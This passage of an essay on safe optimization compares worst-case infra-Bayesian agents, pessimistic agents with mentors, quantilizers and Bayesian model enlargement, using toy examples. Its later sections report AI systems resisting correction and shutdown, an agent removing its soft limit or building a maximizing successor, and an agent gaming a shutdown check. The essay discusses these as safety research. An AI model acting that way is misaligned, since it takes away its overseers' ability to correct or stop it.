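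Worst-case planners also need a special way of learning, because otherwise they can abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and two others, which are either both black or both yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent is told so and wins 1 for guessing its colour correctly. A plan to guess black wins two times in three whichever pair is in the urn, but a plan to guess red wins only one time in three if the pair is black, so the agent plans to guess black.

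The agent now learns that the ball isn't yellow. Suppose it simply applies Bayes' rule to each possibility. If the pair is yellow, the ball must be red, and guessing black is certain to lose. Guessing red wins at least one time in three whatever the pair is, so the agent switches to red. The infra-Bayesian rule also records the value that each distribution gave to the outcomes now ruled out. If the pair is yellow, the yellow draws had already contributed 2/3 to the plan's value. When the agent counts this, guessing black is still worth 2/3 at worst and guessing red 1/3, so it keeps to its plan.

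Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first learning program of this kind and tested it on small problems. In one, the program chose between two levers. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change every round. The program always chose the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian programs it was compared with could do worse, but each assigned probability 1 to one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian program with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

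Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second box alone. The program chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but it was given the whole setup in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test had a trap. One of two levers paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever also sometimes cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program left open whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian ones started with a probability for it. The table gives the median regret, measured against the best policy for that world:

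| Worlds that were risky | Program | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian program did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse lever in those worlds adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls.

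This is evidence about bad priors, not missing hypotheses, because every program's hypotheses included the possibility of a trap. The Bayesian that did badly had given the trap too little probability. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines worst-case planning with the very broad hypothesis space of the first answer. Its agent selects models of the world in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

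Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. A bold policy is worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under them, and a careful one is worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The bold policy has the higher expected value, 0.82 against 0.49. With β = 0.95 the agent keeps the first two models, so it compares the policies' worst-case values, 0.1 and 0.4, and chooses the careful policy. With β = 0.85 it keeps only the first model and chooses the bold one.

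An agent like this would seldom explore, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor would do better under those models than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

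Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that a program can detect within certain limits of time and memory, the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a second model, which matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence from before E can separate the two. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or turns to the mentor.

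Nobody has to describe E or know that it is dangerous. In the first answer, an equally likely bonus cancelled out a possible harm of 20 from plan 1000. A pessimist counts the harm and ignores the bonus. A pessimist can still use plans that people have often tried, because experience has made it very unlikely that they lead straight to disaster.

The protection requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1/100 and c is 1/1,000, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 to keep the risk of causing E below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, to raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The agent also avoids new events that would be good, since none of them looks useful to it. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Chris Gaskett, who found in 2003 that planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

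But the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, no matter how high β is.

Like the convergence theorems of the first answer, these results assume that the agent's models include the true world. Nobody can compute the beliefs of an agent with a set of models that broad. A practical version would be protected from a new kind of disaster only if one of its models predicted that disaster.

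## Where the answers part

The answers can lead an agent to different choices, and the thousand plans allow a direct comparison of three of them. A maximizer takes plan 1000. An agent whose catch-all covers only the untried plans, 991 to 1000, takes plan 990. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from plans 901 to 1000. Their expected results depend on which plan carries the harm of 20:

| Agent | Harm on plan 1000 | Harm on plan 990 | Harm equally likely on any plan |
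|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | −19 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Catch-all on plans 991 to 1000 | 0.99 | −19.01 | 0.97 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.7505 | 0.7505 | 0.9305 |

The catch-all agent does very well if the harm is on a plan it suspected, but very badly if the harm is on plan 990, the plan it fell back on. People could have tried that plan without noticing a harm that takes years to appear. The quantilizer never comes first, but it never falls below 0.7505.

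Quantilizing helps when harm tends to fall on the plans with the highest proxy values and the agent can't tell which plan is harmful. Ordinary uncertainty isn't enough. If the agent knew that each of the top hundred plans was equally likely to carry the harm, plan 1000 would have a 1% chance of harm and an expected value of 0.8, so maximizing would still beat quantilizing. Quantilizing does better only if plan 1000's chance of harm is above about 1.25%. Its advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to estimate these probabilities correctly.

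### Putting the danger into the model

Armstrong argued against soft methods that if designers have reason to expect harm from the highest-scoring plans, they can build that reason into the agent's probabilities and let it maximize. Softness then looks redundant, because under any probabilities, the average expected value of the plans a quantilizer chooses among can't exceed the expected value of the best one.

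An agent with accurate beliefs about its proxy's errors doesn't chase the highest scores either. Suppose the true rewards of its options follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors also follow a bell curve around 0, usually with a standard deviation of 0.5, but for one option in a hundred the standard deviation is 10. Bayes' rule then gives these expected true rewards:

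| Proxy score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 1.59 | 2.31 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

A score of 6 almost certainly comes from one of the large errors, so the agent prefers an option that scores 3. The *AISC team report* found a similar pattern in examples where the size of the error varied between actions. In another example, the errors cluster around three values, and the expected true reward rises and falls in the middle of the range as well. An agent with an accurate model would avoid the options in those dips, but a quantilizer keeps every option above its cut-off.

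Defenders of softness doubt that anyone can supply such accurate beliefs. The figures above depend on knowing that one error in a hundred comes from a much wider bell curve. Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know how the errors are distributed, because the error is the difference between the proxy and the true reward, and nobody can write down the true reward.

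The driver in the minefield also had a reason to choose at random, which we can quantify using the thousand plans. Suppose an opponent knows the agent's method, but not its random draws, and decides where to put the harm. Any agent that always takes one particular plan loses 20. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 can guarantee an expected 0.8005, and no other rule can guarantee more. A Bayesian could try to imitate the quantilizer with a prior on which the chance of harm rises steadily from 0.0025% on plan 801 to about 1% on plan 1000. Each of the top 200 plans is then worth exactly 0.8005, so the agent has no reason to prefer one of them or to pick at random. If it breaks the tie by taking the highest score, it chooses plan 1000 again. Searching for the highest proxy score has an effect similar to facing an opponent when it leads the agent to the plan with the largest error, even though no opponent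 placed the errors.

Expressing uncertainty about the reward can even make an agent bolder. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* considers a common way of training language models, which treats the choice of an answer as an inference about which answer is best. It assumes that the chance that an answer with reward r is best is proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Averaging over an uncertain reward then gives an effective reward of

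λ × log E[exp(r / λ)]

which, for a bell curve, is the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.25, an answer worth 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 1.3, and beats an answer that is certain to be worth 1. A defender of maximizing can fairly blame the exponential assumption, since ordinary expected reward ignores the spread. But designers who put their doubts into a model still have to check what the model does with them.

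Which side is right depends on what the designers know. If they know which plans are most exposed, the catch-all does much better than softness, getting 0.99 against 0.7505. If they know only that very high scores tend to mislead, they can't tell the agent which plan to avoid. They can also combine the two by using a quantilizer that ranks the plans after the catch-all has lowered the value of the untried ones. It picks from plans 891 to 990 and gets 0.9405 if the harm is on plan 1000 and 0.7405 if it is on plan 990, so it avoids both disasters in the first table. Enlarging the model therefore makes softness redundant only if the enlarged model is right.

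The essay *When to use quantilization* lists conditions that help decide whether quantilization suits a particular task. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough. People must state or demonstrate everything important, and the agent must not reduce the frequency of rare, very large benefits that nobody has noticed. The proxy reward must also rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The essay leaves the question of whether any important task meets all these conditions to experiments.

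### Correcting the correction

The *AISC team report* argues against relying on better beliefs. To allow for its proxy's errors, an agent needs a belief about how the proxy relates to the true reward. In practice, it has only an estimate of the ideal belief, so the expected reward it calculates and maximizes is a new proxy. If it adds a belief about the errors in its first belief, it gets a third proxy, and so on. The report concludes that there is a Goodhart's law one level above every level of Bayesian reasoning.

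A small example shows why each level has the same problem. Two plans are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the higher estimate, and that estimate is +1 three times in four. On average, then, it expects 0.5 and gets 0. With ten plans it expects about 0.998. The agent could correct for this if it knew how large its errors usually were, but any mistake in the correction would also mislead it.

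The team still hopes that the first level of correction helps, because the corrected proxy is closer to the truth, but doubts that further levels do. The agent's first belief should already contain everything it knows, so if a second level improves on it, the agent did a poor job the first time. This argument is persuasive for an agent that keeps rethinking the same information, but it doesn't count against learning something new. When the food inspector realized that her test strips might be contaminated, she could open a new box and test again. The regress shows that reflection alone can't make unlimited maximization safe, but it doesn't settle how much an agent can gain from evidence.

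*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* recommends calibration, which means adjusting estimates to match the record of past results. Using this record doesn't require another layer of beliefs. If plans that the agent valued at 0.9 have brought 0.7 on average, it should treat the next estimate of 0.9 as 0.7. Unlike Bayesian updating, calibration works even if none of the agent's hypotheses is true, but only for the kinds of estimate that appear often in the record.

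Someone who favours enlarging the model can reply that softness has a regress of its own, since q and the base policy also have to come from somewhere. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* offers a way to derive q from data. Designers measure how far the proxy is from the true reward, on average, over ordinary plans, and use this average error as the k in the quantilizer's guarantee, its mean score minus k/q. With the thousand plans, the best choice works out as

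q = √(2k)

which is 0.2 if k is 0.02 and 0.1 if k is 0.005. The agent optimizes harder as the proxy gets better.

But k is an estimate too. Suppose the designers check 100 of the thousand plans at random. Nine times in ten they will miss plan 1000 and measure an error of zero, so under the formula they should build a maximizer. The essay would add a statistical margin to the measured error, but a margin that allows for rare, enormous harms is very wide. After 100 harmless trials, the designers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of plans are harmful. If a harm could be as large as 20, k could be as high as 0.6, and they should imitate the base policy.

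So the regress applies to both sides, but not equally. Suppose the designers believe that k is 0.02 when it is 0.08, because the harm on plan 1000 is 80 instead of 20. They choose q = 0.2 and get 0.5005, which is 0.1 less than the 0.6005 they would have got from the best choice, q = 0.4. A maximizer whose model leaves out the same harm gets −79. The damage from an error in the base policy is also proportional to the error's size. If the base policy takes plan 1000 twice as often as the designers think, the expected harm from that plan doubles.

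The answers also differ because the maximizer searches through a thousand plans and finds the one its model overrates, whereas the designers choose q once. If they tried fifty base policies and kept the one that looked safest, they would be searching too, and would probably pick one whose risks they had underestimated. The same goes for lowering q a little each year because nothing has gone wrong yet. A commenter on the essay thought this would be hard to resist, since each step brings a gain and people may not notice they have gone too far until it is too late.

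Experiments could show how much the asymmetry matters outside toy examples. Researchers would need tasks with a known true reward. They could then worsen the agent's beliefs in some runs and the estimate of k or the base policy in others, and compare how fast the results decline.

### The agent's reasons and the designer's

Whether it is rational to optimize less hard also depends on who is choosing. An agent that is certain the true reward equals the proxy score values plan 1000 at 1 and quantilizing at 0.9505, so it expects quantilizing to lose 0.0495 with no compensating benefit.

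The agent's designer faces a different choice, between building a maximizer and building a quantilizer. From earlier projects, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the plan an agent ranks highest has a hidden harm of 20. Her expected reward from the maximizer is then 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 0. The quantilizer picks that plan only one time in a hundred, so her expected reward from it is 0.9505 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.9405. To maximize her own expected reward, she should build the quantilizer whenever she thinks the chance of such a harm is above 1 in 400.

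If she has a particular reason to suspect plan 1000, she should tell the agent. But her doubt is about the agent's judgment, so it applies to whichever plan the agent ends up preferring. If she marks down plan 1000, the agent moves to plan 999, and she has the same doubt about that. An employer who sets a spending limit for a new manager is in a similar position. The limit has to hold even when the manager is sure that a purchase is a bargain, because the employer doesn't yet know how far to trust his confidence.

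The AISC team's best guess is that a good prior must contain everything the designer knows about where the proxy might fail, possibly including rules such as "don't kill people". But it says it is confused about what would make such a prior correct. If designers could build one, the agent would share their doubts about the proxy, and this dispute would be resolved.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* gives an example from schools. If a school pays teachers for every extra point on a test, even good teachers will teach to the test. If it pays a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about their work can ignore the test because they expect their students to reach the mark anyway, though weak teachers will still teach to it. All the teachers are responding rationally to their pay, and the school is rational to stop rewarding points above the pass mark.

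Neth similarly argues that an AI system that satisfies the axioms of decision theory maximizes some utility function but could still kill everyone. Savage's theorem therefore gives a designer no reason to want a maximizer unless she trusts its utility function. The agent that Marklund and colleagues describe also makes no mistakes by its own standard, yet its designer benefits from limiting it.

Under this division, the agent may have a reason to undo the designer's work. If it cares about the proxy and merely follows a soft rule, it would expect to do better without the rule. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* accepts that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes, and suggests penalizing plans that give the agent much more power than expected. The essay derives its rule from a stated guarantee, which makes the rule more principled than a q picked by feel. But it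 expects soft optimization to serve as a stopgap, used on early powerful systems to help find a more permanent solution.

Recent papers reach different conclusions about whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model researchers who train an agent until its values match people's in nearly every state of the world, then let it optimize without limit. The paper proves that if people regard no state as perfect and the researchers' test tolerates an error in even one state, a value function that leads to the worst possible outcome can pass the test.

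Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches, which has four states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent could agree about the first three but value the crash at 1. With twenty switches there are over a million states, so to exclude such an agent, a test would have to tolerate fewer than one error in a million. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should consider limits on optimization, such as quantilizers, and not rely only on training before deployment. If one setting of the twenty switches causes a crash and the base policy sets them at random, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose that setting about once in 100,000 decisions. The theorem shows that a catastrophic value function can pass the test, but not how often training would produce one.

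*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against satisficers and quantilizers because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, which significantly reduces performance. It considers their benefits unlikely to justify that loss. In the example with a thousand plans, the loss is only about 5% of the score, because many plans are nearly as good as the best. The loss would be far greater for a task like finding a cure that only one plan in a million would achieve, since a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would find that cure once in 100,000 attempts. Many people want advanced AI for tasks of this kind, so the objection is serious.

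Researchers could test the designer's case by building the same doubts into one agent as beliefs and into another as a fixed limit. They could then see which agent gets better results as both become more capable, and whether the limited one tries to remove its limit.

### When mistakes can be undone

A maximizer that chooses a plan every day can learn from one loss of 20 and make up for it, unless the harm ends the series. Over a year, with the harm on plan 1000, the expected totals for it and three other agents are roughly:

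| Agent | Agent recovers | Harm ends the series |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 345 | −19 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 327 | 73 |
| Base policy | 177 | 147 |
| Catch-all on plans 991 to 1000 | 361 | 361 |

If the agent can recover, quantilizing is mostly a waste. The quantilizer gives up some reward every day and still has a 97% chance of picking plan 1000 at some point in the year. If the agent can't recover, the quantilizer beats the maximizer, but it only postpones the disaster, and plain imitation does better. So permanent harm is a reason for caution, but over a long series of decisions the agent needs to be much more cautious than q = 0.1 makes it.

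Maier and colleagues argue that we should expect the worse version, because they think strong optimization favours AI systems that resist correction, perhaps before anyone has noticed a problem. They therefore want to set a limit beforehand, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. Neth's strategy of stopping when things get worse needs a working off switch, and he notes that language models have shown some resistance to shutdown. He still thinks this problem is probably easier than finding a good proxy for every situation. People can also get in the way of stopping, since an institution may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a target that is plainly failing.

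Asking for help complements softness well, but can replace it only if the helper is very reliable. Suppose the agent shows its chosen plan to a person who spots the harm 90% of the time, and picks again if she objects. The maximizer then gets 0.9 × 0.999 − 0.1 × 19, or about −1. The person would have to spot the harm about 98.8% of the time for the maximizer to match a quantilizer that never asks. A quantilizer that does ask gets about 0.93, because it seldom proposes the harmful plan.

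For any particular task, the answer to this dispute depends on facts people can find out: how soon harms show up, how often a reviewer catches them, and whether the agent accepts being stopped.

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes an automatic check that runs before the agent acts. Designers describe what they want in several overlapping ways and keep some of the descriptions out of the agent's planning. For example, an agent that has to bring coffee might plan only for a hot cup on the desk within five minutes. The held-back descriptions say that the building's water and power use stays normal, that there are no loud noises, and that the number of people in the house doesn't change. If the plan would violate any of these, the agent shuts down. Nobody has to foresee how the plan might go wrong, as long as the problem affects something the held-back descriptions cover.

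An agent that knew about the test might treat it as an obstacle. The essay's solution is to give the agent a conditional goal of fetching the coffee if the description of the goal is sound and shutting down otherwise. Such an agent would want an accurate result, as a patient does from a medical test. But it could be very difficult to get the agent to treat the soundness of its goal as a fixed fact that it can discover but not influence.

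One commenter objected that there is no principled difference between solving a problem cleverly and exploiting a badly described goal, so a test that blocks one will block the other. The author replied that the held-back descriptions contain only things people actually want, so a clever plan that serves them should pass. That reply works for the descriptions about noise and electricity, but less well for another on the essay's list, that the agent should use the kettle in the kitchen, because it describes how people expect someone to make coffee. The test also loses its value if designers keep rewriting the goal until the agent's plans pass, because they are then optimizing for the test as well.
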